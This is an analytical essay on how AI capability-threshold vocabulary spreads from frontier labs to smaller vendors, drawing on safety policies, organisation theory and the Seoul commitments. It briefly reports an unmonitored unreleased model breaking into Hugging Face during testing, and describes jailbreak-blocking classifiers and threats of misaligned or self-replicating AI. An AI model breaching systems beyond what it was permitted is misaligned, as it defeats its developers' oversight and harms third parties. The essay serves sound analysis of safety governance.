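# How Frontier Labs' Capability Threshold Vocabulary Spreads to Small Developers and Vendors

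## What capability thresholds mean at the labs that introduced them

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which an AI model requires stronger safeguards. These safeguards limit misuse of the model or theft of its weights, the trained numbers that make it up. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first policy built on such thresholds, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. Such policies are generally called frontier safety frameworks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts eleven companies besides Anthropic that had one by early 2026.

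The terms have since spread well beyond the companies that coined them. A group of companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish such frameworks, lawmakers in several places drew on them, and small developers, software vendors and consultancies now use the same terms about their own products. Whether these groups have adopted anything more than the terms depends on what the terms originally meant, which takes some care to establish because Anthropic has changed its own usage more than once, most of all in 2026.

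### The if-then form

In 2023 Anthropic wanted rules for dangers that its models did not yet pose. Anthropic (2026) describes the approach it chose as conditional, or "if-then", commitments: if a model can do X, then safeguard Y must be in place first. For example, X might be enough skill in biology to help someone make a weapon, and Y might be filters on the model's answers and security controls on its weights.

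The word "first" matters because a company that adds the filters after release is only reacting to a problem. The if-then form sets the order before anyone knows how much a launch will be worth or how late the safeguards are running. Anthropic hoped this would put pressure on its own staff and believes it did, since the company developed more accurate filters for dangerous content to comply with the policy.

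The weak point is the test for X, which depends on elicitation, the effort to bring out everything a model can do. With too little elicitation, a model that has X can score too low to trigger the "then". Reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or sampling many answers and keeping the best. It thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

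### Levels borrowed from biology laboratories

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on laboratory biosafety levels (BSLs). US laboratories use four biosafety levels, from BSL-1 for organisms that do not normally make healthy adults ill to BSL-4 for those such as Ebola virus, with stricter containment at each level. ASL-2 likewise required one set of safeguards, and ASL-3 a stricter set for more capable models. Anthropic deliberately left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, hoping to define them further once it better understood what such models could do.

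The analogy with biosafety levels is weaker than it seems. A biologist usually knows what an organism does before choosing a room for it, but an AI developer has to test a model to find out what it can do. American health agencies also publish the biosafety levels for laboratories across the country, whereas Anthropic alone defines the ASLs, decides which of its models they apply to, and rewrites them when it sees fit. The company's phrase "ASL-3 Standard" can mislead readers on this point, because it refers to a standard that Anthropic sets for itself.

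In 2023 an ASL could describe a model as well as its safeguards. Since version 2.0 of the policy, from October 2024, the term has referred only to groups of safeguards, and a separate term, Capability Threshold, covers what the model can do, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4. Strictly speaking, then, the phrase "ASL-3 model" is incorrect, because ASL-3 refers to the protections under which Anthropic runs a model.

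OpenAI and Google label the ability instead. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. The main thresholds in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, are Critical Capability Levels. Google sets them by tracing the foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and identifying the minimum abilities a model would need to lead to that harm. In April 2026 it added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for risks that are significant but not severe.

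| Company | Term | What the term names | What becomes due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ASL-2, ASL-3 | A set of safeguards | The set itself, for models that may have reached a matching threshold |
| OpenAI | High | Ability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI | Critical | Ability that could open unprecedented routes to severe harm | Safeguards during development as well |
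| Google | Tracked Capability Level | Ability that may pose significant risk | A lighter version of the process for Critical levels |
| Google | Critical Capability Level | The least ability a model needs to cause severe harm | Safeguards, and a written safety case to support the decision to release |

The rows do not convert into one another or form a single scale. For example, "ASL-3" describes what a company does, while "High" describes what a model can do.

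### A threshold at work: Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it put under ASL-3 protections. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains the decision in detail, from the potential harm to the safeguards against it.

Anthropic set its CBRN-3 threshold at a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, roughly an undergraduate science degree, obtain, make or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It kept its detailed scenarios private to avoid encouraging attempts. Biosecurity specialists had told the company that such projects require knowledge and skill and often fail at some bottleneck, and that a model would add danger mostly by assisting over a long period and many exchanges. Anthropic aimed to prevent this extended help, not to stop someone from looking up the formula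 for sarin.

Anthropic's account of the activation compared the models' test results in words, without scores. The earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 had improved somewhat on tasks that stand in for steps in making a biological weapon, but it was still far enough below the threshold to need only ASL-2. Opus 4 did clearly better on some of these tasks, including ones about acquiring viruses. Its behaviour in sessions with expert red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, was also more concerning. Some outside testers reported that it differed in kind from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4 also improved but remained well below the threshold.

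Anthropic's deployment measures concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that reliably get past a system's defences. The main barrier was a set of classifiers, separate language models that check what users type and what Claude answers in real time and block a narrow range of content. To train them, Anthropic sorted uses into prohibited, permissible but close to the threat, and clearly fine, then generated artificial examples of each. It backed the classifiers with slower monitoring of traffic, a bug bounty for outsiders who find a universal jailbreak, and vendors who watch forums and black markets for new ones. It planned to strengthen the classifiers within days or weeks of finding a jailbreak. Vetted organisations could get exemptions for legitimate research. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons, one of the four kinds of weapon in the threshold.

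The security measures were meant to protect the model's weights, because anyone who stole them could run the model without these defences. Anthropic described more than 100 new security controls. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The files are very large, so a slow transfer gives defenders time to notice a theft. Another control gives employees only temporary access to the weights, and requires them to authenticate with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. About 5.2% of staff worked in security or related roles, just inside the 5–10% that the ASL-3 standard anticipated.

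Anthropic designed these controls against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and basic insiders. They did not cover sophisticated insiders or state programmes that single out Anthropic. The company had excluded sophisticated insiders in a policy revision that took effect on 14 May, the same month as the launch. It argued that the weapons threat depends on large numbers of people having an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause this than theft. The argument is reasonable, but the timing shows how easily a company can adjust its own standard just before it applies.

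Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Opus 4 as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the capability threshold, though it never found that it had. It kept testing and reserved the right to return to ASL-2. It conceded that outsiders had found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, for which it had identified fixes, and that the first version of the arrangement would almost certainly be imperfect.

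Anthropic still could not settle the question by February 2026. It wrote that its models now passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but that passing was not strong evidence that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". The most important practical lesson of the case is probably that even when a threshold is clearly written, it can be very hard to tell whether a model has reached it.

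### Six parts

The Opus 4 case has six parts, and a threshold needs all six to change what a company does. Readers who encounter the vocabulary elsewhere can check for the same parts.

1. A named harm. For Opus 4 this was weapons made with a model's help by people with modest training. To check it, try to state who would do what with the model. "High-risk uses" is not an answer.
2. A testable level. CBRN-3 specifies the kind of user and the kind of help. The check is whether any imaginable test result would put a model over the line. If none would, the level is decoration.
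3. A reported test. Anthropic compared Opus 4 with earlier models and brought in outside testers. Look in the model card, the document published with a model that describes its making, uses, tests and limits (large labs often call it a system card), for named tests, results for that particular model, and some account of elicitation.
4. A safeguard. Opus 4 got classifiers and controls on its weights. Here the thing to look for is a measure aimed at the named harm, which the company itself operates and which goes beyond what it did for weaker models.
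5. A consequence if the safeguard is missing. The policy in force at the time, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, was a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections. Find the equivalent sentence about what the company will not do, and then find out who can waive it.
6. An outside check. Outside red-teamers tried the model, and auditors reviewed an early design of the security controls and suggested improvements. A reader can ask who the outsiders were, what they had access to, and whether they could publish what they found.

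Anthropic's own case does not fully meet all six parts. The harm and the safeguards are specific, but the level was clear on paper and unclear in practice. The outside check covered only parts of the work, and Anthropic alone decided whether ASL-3 applied. It would be unfair to hold a firm of twenty people to a higher standard than this, but readers can still reasonably ask which of the six parts such a firm has at all.

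### What changed in 2026

Anthropic had been loosening the testable level for some time. Its first policy set out evaluations in advance, and details such as how much computing power to spend on elicitation and a sixfold safety buffer between current models and the threshold. Version 2.0 instead required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the threshold. Anthropic explained that fixed tests go out of date, which is true, but an argument is harder for outsiders to check than a number.

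Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. It has a table that lists, for each capability threshold, Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". At several thresholds, they call for a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely.

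Anthropic's main justification is a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses to build protections while the rest continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also argued that the tests were ambiguous, which left it with a weak public case for action, and that federal policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. It also cited RAND researchers, who describe their highest standard for securing model weights as "currently not possible". Google makes a milder version of the collective action argument, that some protections benefit society much less unless the whole industry adopts them.

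Anthropic still uses ASLs, but in a reduced role. Appendix B explains that the term now applies to the protections Anthropic maintains on existing models. For future levels of ability, Anthropic no longer lists required controls in advance, an approach it found "overly rigid", and prefers to ask what sort of argument a developer should be able to make. ASL-3 is therefore the last defined level. References to ASL-4 standards disappeared from the policy, as Williams and Freund note. Anthropic had never clearly defined those standards, so anyone who advertises readiness for ASL-4 today is claiming to meet a requirement that does not exist.

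Of the six parts, version 3.0 weakened the consequence most. Williams and Freund read the old wording as implying that Anthropic would stop development and deployment if it could not keep risks acceptable, and they conclude that version 3.0 dropped this commitment. They also point out that it had always been weaker than many people believed, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if a competitor reached the same threshold without equivalent ones. Appendix A now says that Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed in two situations. In the first, it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that all such rivals can make strong safety arguments, and it has not yet matched them. Anthropic admits that in many cases it will not have the information to tell whether either situation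 applies, and outside readers will have even less.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to find the case for it fairly persuasive. Under the old rules, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger enormous costs, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare it. They would rather the company be honest about its constraints than make a promise it would not keep. Anthropic also kept its existing protections and took on new duties to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals and a Risk Report every three to six months. Many companies modelled their frameworks on the RSP, however, and Williams and Freund worry that some may copy the retreat without the added disclosure.

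Version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, is the newest version listed on Anthropic's policy page, which was last updated on 2 December. It keeps the three-column structure and the note on ASLs. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could help with known types of chemical or biological weapons. For models that could help with novel types, it promises to extend protections at least as strong to a wider set of uses. Anthropic had already clarified in version 3.1 that it may pause whenever it sees fit. It now adds that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases that Appendix A does not cover, but this wording expresses an attitude, and nobody could show that the company had broken it.

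The threshold for automated AI research shows how unsettled the definitions are. In February it was a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. By July it would be met if either Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or the company observed or expected a doubling in the rate of AI progress that plausibly came in substantial part from automation. A doubled rate means two normal years of progress in one. If computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, the combined gain is 9×, so a doubled rate gives 9 × 9, or 81×, in a year. Anthropic concedes in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

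*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a securities filing of 10 November that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic judged, with uncertainty, that this model had not met it. The two statements are compatible because the filing concerned a trend and the system card a single model. Although the threshold was numerical, applying it still required judgement. The evaluation organisation METR had earlier calculated from Anthropic's unredacted figures that progress up to July had sped up by a factor of 1.97, against a threshold of 2, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not yet been met.

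Under version 3.4, meeting that threshold obliges Anthropic to pursue its own plans, such as comprehensive logging of its AI development and ambitious security research, but does not oblige it to stop. Three weeks later, Anthropic nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In the essay behind the news, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), presents the company's steps as voluntary moves towards a legal framework he would like to see. He still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable.

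The vocabulary of the test documents has also changed. In its September 2026 summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model had "CB-1 capabilities" (it could meaningfully help someone with basic training synthesise a known weapon) but fell short of CB-2, the level at which a model could replace the rare experts needed for a novel weapon. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes an "autonomy threat model 1" about misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits Fable with "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards". These newer labels separate the model's abilities from the company's protections, as the 2024 definition of ASL implied they should.

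OpenAI is also changing its terms. On 18 August 2026, the company announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI had concluded that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. During testing, another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated its capabilities. It has since made monitoring compulsory in reinforcement learning for its most capable models, which requires about 20% more computing.

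## Why organisations copy safety language, and what theory predicts

Anthropic and OpenAI are still rewriting their capability threshold terms, so a company that borrows them today adopts words whose meaning is unsettled. Many companies borrow them anyway. The best explanations for this predate AI safety policies by decades. Sociologists developed some of them by studying schools, hospitals and a television station, and an economist developed another by studying the job market. The explanations disagree about whether practice tends to follow the words, which is the most important question here.

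### How organisations grow alike

In 1979 Walter Powell, then a new assistant professor at Yale's management school, noticed that students who came to class in jeans and bright colours changed into white shirts and navy jackets when consulting firms arrived to recruit. Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity*, recounts how Powell and a colleague, Paul DiMaggio, then asked why whole organisations do much the same. Their paper, *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983, reprinted 2000), argues that once a group of organisations becomes a recognisable field, the people who run them make them more and more similar, even while trying to change them. It describes three processes that produce this similarity.

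Coercive pressure comes from whoever an organisation depends on. Harrison's example is WNET, a New York public television station. It relied on government money that the Reagan administration had cut, so it was under pressure to conform and not upset its critics in Washington. A likely AI equivalent is a large customer's purchasing questionnaire with a box for "frontier safety framework". Vendors that want the contract will find some basis for saying they have one.

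In the mimetic process, organisations imitate others, and they do so most when they are uncertain. A small developer without biosecurity staff is unlikely to be able to work out how much biological skill in a model is too much. Copying a leading lab's policy saves the effort and is easy to defend later. AI testing is very uncertain, since even Anthropic struggles to tell whether its models have reached some of its thresholds.

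Normative pressure comes from shared professions and advisers. People carry habits from one employer to the next, and consultants carry them from client to client. DiMaggio and Powell write that consulting firms spread "a few organizational models throughout the land". The broadcaster WNET had many small, independent departments until consultants proposed a more top-down structure, after which it resembled other broadcasters. In AI, a compliance adviser with twenty clients could give all of them the same safety policy outline.

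In practice the three overlap, and all of them may shape a single policy. They explain why documents look alike, but not whether anyone acts on them.

### Why policy and practice separate

Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt formal rules and departments partly to look legitimate, whether or not these help to coordinate the work, which was the usual explanation for them. A company puts up No Smoking signs, enforced or not, because without them it could be accused of negligence. It hires economists whose analyses perhaps nobody reads or believes, because the analyses reassure investors and, if a plan fails, help managers show that they were prudent. Vocabulary alone can also add legitimacy, since "affixing the right labels to activities can change them into valuable services", as Meyer and Rowan write.

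A formal rule can get in the way of the work. Suppose a start-up's policy requires three weeks of expert testing before each release, and its customers want the new model on Monday. Meyer and Rowan list four partial solutions, each with a drawback. The company can reject the rule and lose the support that came with it. It can follow the rule rigidly and cut itself off from outsiders who want something else. It can admit that the rule does not fit, or promise to reform, which concedes that its present arrangements are inadequate. Many organisations prefer decoupling, which means keeping the formal policy while daily practice goes on as before.

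Decoupling lasts because few people look closely. Managers leave the work to professionals. Goals become vague, or refer to activity instead of results, so that hospitals "treat, not cure, patients". Data on results become hard to find, and inspection becomes ceremonial. Accrediting agencies, boards and government departments help sustain decoupling because they often accept credentials at face value. An AI company with a safety committee and a published policy but no reported tests would fit this description closely.

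Meyer and Rowan do not regard decoupling as fraud, and they take no position on whether decoupled organisations are good or bad for society overall. They think people who profess a rule in good faith often work hard behind the scenes to make things go well. A small vendor with a purely ceremonial policy may therefore be quite careful in practice, but its customers cannot learn this from the policy.

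Decoupling should be easiest where outsiders find it hard to judge the product. Meyer and Rowan point out that customers and governments can inspect each car and discredit a bad one, but a court cannot so easily discredit a high school graduate. AI models fall between the two, because any customer can measure a model's speed, price and coding skill, but hardly any can check a claim that it will not help someone make a weapon. The standard of judgement can also shift over time. Meyer and Rowan describe American schools moving from specific training judged by strict criteria to vaguer services judged by certification. Anthropic made a similar move from fixed tests to written arguments, although it had better reasons.

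### When a label is informative

A buyer who sees "ASL-3" on a website wants to know whether a careless company would have written it too. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) analysed this problem for employers, who cannot observe how productive applicants are before hiring them.

In Spence's example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. An amount of education *y* costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2, in money and effort together. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers who get the education end up with 2 − *y\**, so they will not get it if *y\** is greater than 1. More productive workers end up with 2 − *y\**/2, which is more than the 1 they would get without it as long as *y\** is less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore lets the employer tell the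 groups apart, even though education in this example makes nobody more productive. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer could not tell them apart.

Careful and careless vendors can both write "ASL-3" with almost no effort, so the label alone should not change a buyer's mind. A detailed test report is stronger evidence, because a careful vendor has already run the tests and only has to publish the results, while a careless one would have to start testing or invent results. A penalty for false claims also helps, because it makes lying riskier than telling the truth.

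Spence's model fits AI vendors poorly in two respects, and both help worthless labels last. Employers in the model see how each recruit performs and correct their beliefs. A company that buys a chatbot will almost certainly never find out whether its safeguards would have stopped a weapons project, so nothing corrects the belief that the label means something. Spence also assumed that sellers enter the market too rarely to invest in a reputation for honesty, so buyers rely on the cost of the signal instead. A vendor that may have a new name in two years has less reputation to protect than a lab that releases a model every few months, and its label costs nothing, so buyers have neither form of assurance.

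### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a safety label brings a vendor $200,000 in extra profit, and a false claim costs the vendor $2 million if someone catches it (both figures are invented). If the chance of being caught is *p*, the expected penalty is *p* × $2 million. Lying pays when that penalty is less than $200,000, which means when *p* is below 10%.

The vendor could also do the work that the label describes. If the work costs $150,000, the vendor earns $50,000 by doing it, but would earn more by lying whenever *p* is below 7.5%. If the work costs $500,000, the vendor loses money by doing it at any *p*, so the real choice is between lying and saying nothing.

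Wording affects *p* because a penalty requires someone to look into the claim, find proof that it is false, and then get a court, regulator or customer to act. A vendor's false claim that its model scored below 20% on a named biology test is easier to disprove than a false claim that its product is "aligned with ASL-3 principles".

| | Precise false claim | Vague false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Someone looks into it | 30% | 30% |
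| They find proof that it is false | 80% | 10% |
| A penalty follows | 50% | 50% |
| Overall chance of a penalty | 12% | 1.5% |
| Expected penalty | $240,000 | $30,000 |
| Expected result of lying | $40,000 loss | $170,000 gain |

The vague claim would still be profitable if it brought in only $50,000 of sales. If it brought in the original $200,000, the penalty would have to rise above $13 million to deter it. Making claims precise enough to disprove is probably a cheaper remedy than fines on that scale. Regulators have punished some false claims about AI, but the calculation suggests that they will mostly catch companies whose false claims are specific.

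### Can a company talk itself into action?

*CSR as Aspirational Talk* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2013) takes a more hopeful view, arguing that gaps between words and action on corporate social responsibility (CSR) are not necessarily bad, because they can prompt a company to improve. *Talk-action Dynamics* (2021), by the same three researchers, describes aspirational talk as statements an organisation makes about itself that its practice cannot yet match. Such talk starts to bind the organisation when an authorised person says it in public and critical audiences then demand that the organisation live up to it. The paper cites a study of the Equator Principles, social and environmental standards for banks that finance large projects. The study found a "creeping commitment", in which public statements exposed the banks to pressure from campaigners, journalists and their own employees.

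The organisation theorist Nils Brunsson holds nearly the opposite view, that talk in one direction compensates for action in the other. For example, a company can set up a gender equality council, which reassures everyone and lets the company delay action. Christensen and colleagues (2020), in *Timely Hypocrisy?*, accept that this happens but think Brunsson pays too little attention to what talk can do over time.

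They also concede that vague wording lets a company disown any particular reading of its promise while insisting that it has kept it, and that audiences who hear too many grand aspirations stop expecting them to matter. Employees can also turn against the company. *When Aspirational Talk Backfires*, a study of an award-winning sustainability pioneer in the cosmetics industry, found that high aspirations raised employees' moral expectations, which left the company open to charges of hypocrisy when it fell short.

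Anthropic's experience gives the hopeful view some support, since the company believes its policy led its staff to build better filters. But journalists, researchers and competitors read Anthropic's policies line by line, while few people read those of a fine-tuner with six employees. The mechanism that Christensen and colleagues describe has little effect without an audience. Delay is also a bigger problem for capability thresholds than for some other corporate promises. A clothing company that delivers a promised clean supply chain ten years late has still done some good, but safeguards that arrive after a dangerous model's weights are on the internet may achieve nothing.

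A single visit to a company's website will rarely show whether its safety language is an early aspiration or a decoupled policy. Dated versions of the same document are more useful. If the language is starting to bind the company, later versions should contain named tests, results and deadlines, and the company may have delayed or changed a product because someone quoted its policy back to it. Under decoupling, the wording stays the same or softens, and results never appear. A company that admits it has not yet met a standard, by writing "We are working towards ASL-3" rather than "ASL-3 ready", also gives critics something to follow up.

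### The levels of driving automation

The car industry offers an older comparison. In 2014 SAE International, a professional body for engineers, published a standard called J3016 with six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. The most important line is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. At Level 3 the system does all the driving under certain conditions, and the person must take over when prompted. SAE has revised the standard several times without moving that line, and the US road safety agency adopted the levels in 2016.

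Companies' use of the levels drifted from the standard at this line. Around 2019, suppliers including Nvidia began to advertise "Level 2+" systems, and "Level 2++" followed. SAE's J3016 standard defines neither term and rules out fractional levels because they make it unclear who is responsible for driving. Under the standard, a car whose driver must keep watching the road is Level 2. One company used "2+" for hands-free motorway driving, and another used it for the addition of detailed maps.

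This is roughly what we would expect from Spence's argument. A real Level 3 claim is hard to make. Mercedes-Benz needed approval from the German authorities, which it got in 2021, before it could sell its Level 3 system there. "Level 2+" required nobody's approval, so a company with a mediocre system could use the term as easily as one with an excellent system.

SAE could keep its definitions clear but had no power over advertising, and manufacturers assign the levels to their own cars. Engineers and journalists could point out that "2+" was not in the standard, but its use continued. Governments could intervene, but they did so late and against broader claims of self-driving. California passed a law in 2022 against marketing that makes partly automated cars sound autonomous, and in 2025 China's industry ministry told carmakers to stop using terms such as "autonomous driving" to advertise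 driver assistance.

Misuse of AI safety levels is harder to challenge than misuse of driving automation levels. Critics of "Level 2+" could cite a stable text from a body that sold no cars, whereas a critic of a false "ASL-3" claim has to cite one competitor's policy and specify the version. Cars are also easier to check, because a reviewer can drive one on a motorway and soon find out whether the driver has to pay attention. However, many "Level 2+" cars had useful features that basic Level 2 cars lacked, so the label was sometimes informative even though it was unofficial. The same may be true of the labels some AI vendors use.

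### Four predictions

The theories suggest what to expect from small developers, fine-tuners and vendors. Evidence could count against each of these predictions.

1. The cheapest of the six parts should spread furthest. Tier names and lists of harms should be common, and reported tests and stated consequences rare. If most borrowers publish test results for their own models, this is wrong.
2. Precision should follow scrutiny. Companies that answer to a regulator, or that signed a public pledge which others track, should be more specific than vendors whose customers cannot check. Equally specific claims from vendors that nobody watches would count against this.
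3. Policies should resemble one another more than practices do. Expect shared headings and phrases, including terms that the original lab has since dropped, alongside very different amounts of testing. If companies with similar policies also report similar tests, imitation has carried over more than words.
4. Where critics press a company in public, later versions of its policy should gain tests, results and dates, if Christensen and colleagues are right. If the wording stays put or gets vaguer even under that pressure, decoupling is the better explanation.

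## What smaller signatories of the Seoul commitments published and did

If any of the companies that borrowed the frontier labs' vocabulary have adopted more than the words, they are probably those that made a public promise to governments. Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain. Four more joined later. The twenty include the leading American labs, a Korean search company, an Abu Dhabi technology group and a start-up that builds coding models.

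### What they promised

Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which the company would consider a severe risk intolerable unless safeguards reduced it. The company also had to explain how it would check whether a model had crossed a threshold, which safeguards it would use, and what it would do if they fell short. In the extreme case, the signatories agreed not to develop or deploy the model. They also promised to assign internal responsibility for these commitments, be open about how they carried them out, and explain what role, if any, outsiders would have.

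That covers most of the six parts on paper. The outside check is the weakest part, because the words "if any" allow a company to have none. The pledge was voluntary, and a company that missed the deadline faced no penalty.

The text also gave smaller companies a lot of discretion. A signatory could define its thresholds by what a model can do or by other factors, such as estimated risk or the setting in which customers use the model, so it could meet the commitments without adopting a capability threshold. The commitments applied to "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A company with a weaker model still had to produce a framework, but it could reasonably argue that it had nothing to test yet.

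Before Seoul, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frontier safety policies. The fullest comparison of these policies is METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Its first edition, from August 2024, covered three policies, all with capability thresholds. In the March 2025 edition, a month after the deadline, METR counted twelve. It still counted twelve in December 2025, and Williams and Freund also counted twelve in early 2026. So the deadline seems to have prompted one round of new policies and no more after that. All twelve companies are signatories, which suggests that they published because governments had asked them to, a mild form of the coercive pressure that DiMaggio and Powell describe.

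### Twelve frameworks side by side

METR's December comparison breaks the frameworks into nine elements and records which companies have each one. The table gives the totals and the results for the four smaller developers on the list. Naver's results refer to its 2024 framework.

| Element | Frameworks with it (of 12) | Magic | G42 | Naver | Cohere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 12 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
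| Plans to update the policy | 12 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
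| Full elicitation in tests | 7 | No | Yes | No | No |

The order roughly matches the first of the four predictions. Every company has a paragraph on who approves a release, which takes almost no effort to write. Elicitation, which requires skilled people and computing time, comes last.

Eleven of the twelve companies, all except Cohere, state some condition for halting deployment or development. This contradicts the same prediction, which held that such consequences would be rare. The pledge explicitly asked for these conditions, which probably explains most of the result. A promise to stop is also easy for a company to make if it does not expect to have to keep it.

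METR marks an element "yes" if it found a passage on the subject, whatever the passage's quality. G42 has all nine elements, as do Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, while Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA each lack at least one. I doubt this means that G42 manages catastrophic risk better than Amazon does.

NVIDIA gets a "yes" for halting development because it refers to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". Anthropic also gets a "yes", but it made a much more definite commitment to pause training any model as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security until that security was in place. A "no" can also be misleading. Magic gets one for halting deployment, although it promised to have sufficient protective measures before releasing any model beyond the current frontier in coding.

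METR warns on its companion page, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, that listing a document does not mean endorsing its substance. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review that many governments support, also found that implementation was mixed and that outsiders had difficulty verifying the commitments, according to *Second key update*, a summary by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The four smaller companies' actions after publishing are therefore better evidence than the table.

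### Magic: a coding test as a tripwire

Magic is an American start-up whose coding models can take in very long inputs. In July 2024 it published an "AGI Readiness Policy" (AGI is artificial general intelligence), and METR advised on the policy. Clark (2024), a co-founder of Anthropic, called it "another instance of a Responsible Scaling Policy" in *Import AI 378*. He was already using the name of Anthropic's policy as a general term ten months after that policy first appeared.

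Magic had no frontier model at the time and designed its policy accordingly. At the end of each training run, its engineers test the model on LiveCodeBench, a public collection of programming problems, and on private coding tests. If a model solves more than 50% of the LiveCodeBench problems, Magic must add a full set of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards to the policy before it develops the model much further or releases it. If the dangerous-capability tests are not ready by then, development stops until they are. If a model crosses a "red line" on those tests, Magic must put safeguards in place and, in the worst case, pause development.

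Using a coding test as a proxy for dangerous capabilities makes sense for a firm that cannot afford a biosecurity team. The test is cheap to run, and a model that programs badly is unlikely to automate AI research or run sophisticated cyberattacks, two of the four dangers Magic names. The other two are a model that copies itself and survives on its own, and help with biological weapons. A coding score is a poor proxy for the biological weapons danger, since a model could know a great deal of virology and still program badly.

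Magic's descriptions of dangerous capabilities, as METR quotes them, are more concrete than those of several much larger companies. One describes a model that makes it at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert to find new zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the software's maker. If finding one hypothetically costs $500,000 now, a model that cut the cost to $50,000 would meet that description. But Magic calls these levels illustrative and left the actual tests for later.

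Two years on, the tests matter much more. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (8 September 2026) reports that the company matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the computing, for roughly $0.5 million. A run ten times larger, which cost about $4 million, produced a model that predicted unseen text better than every open base model Magic tested. After brief reinforcement learning, it solved 72% of a private set of competition maths problems, compared with 65% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

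Magic does not give a LiveCodeBench score, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model has passed the 50% threshold. It probably has, or will soon. The model scored more than 90% on the 2026 AIME, a hard American maths contest for school pupils, after very little training of this kind, and Magic's stated aim is to build the best model for coding and automated AI research. The company may since have raised the threshold, which its policy allows with board approval and input from outside advisers.

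The post has no results from dangerous-capability tests either. Magic has not broken its promise about deployment, because it has not released the model. It is less clear whether Magic is keeping its promise about development. Magic writes that it will now scale up reinforcement learning on long tasks, and adds in a footnote that it plans to release an updated policy covering deployment gates and safety requirements during that training. If the model is past 50%, the 2024 policy requires the dangerous-capability tests to come first. Magic may have prepared them privately, but it has published only its progress.

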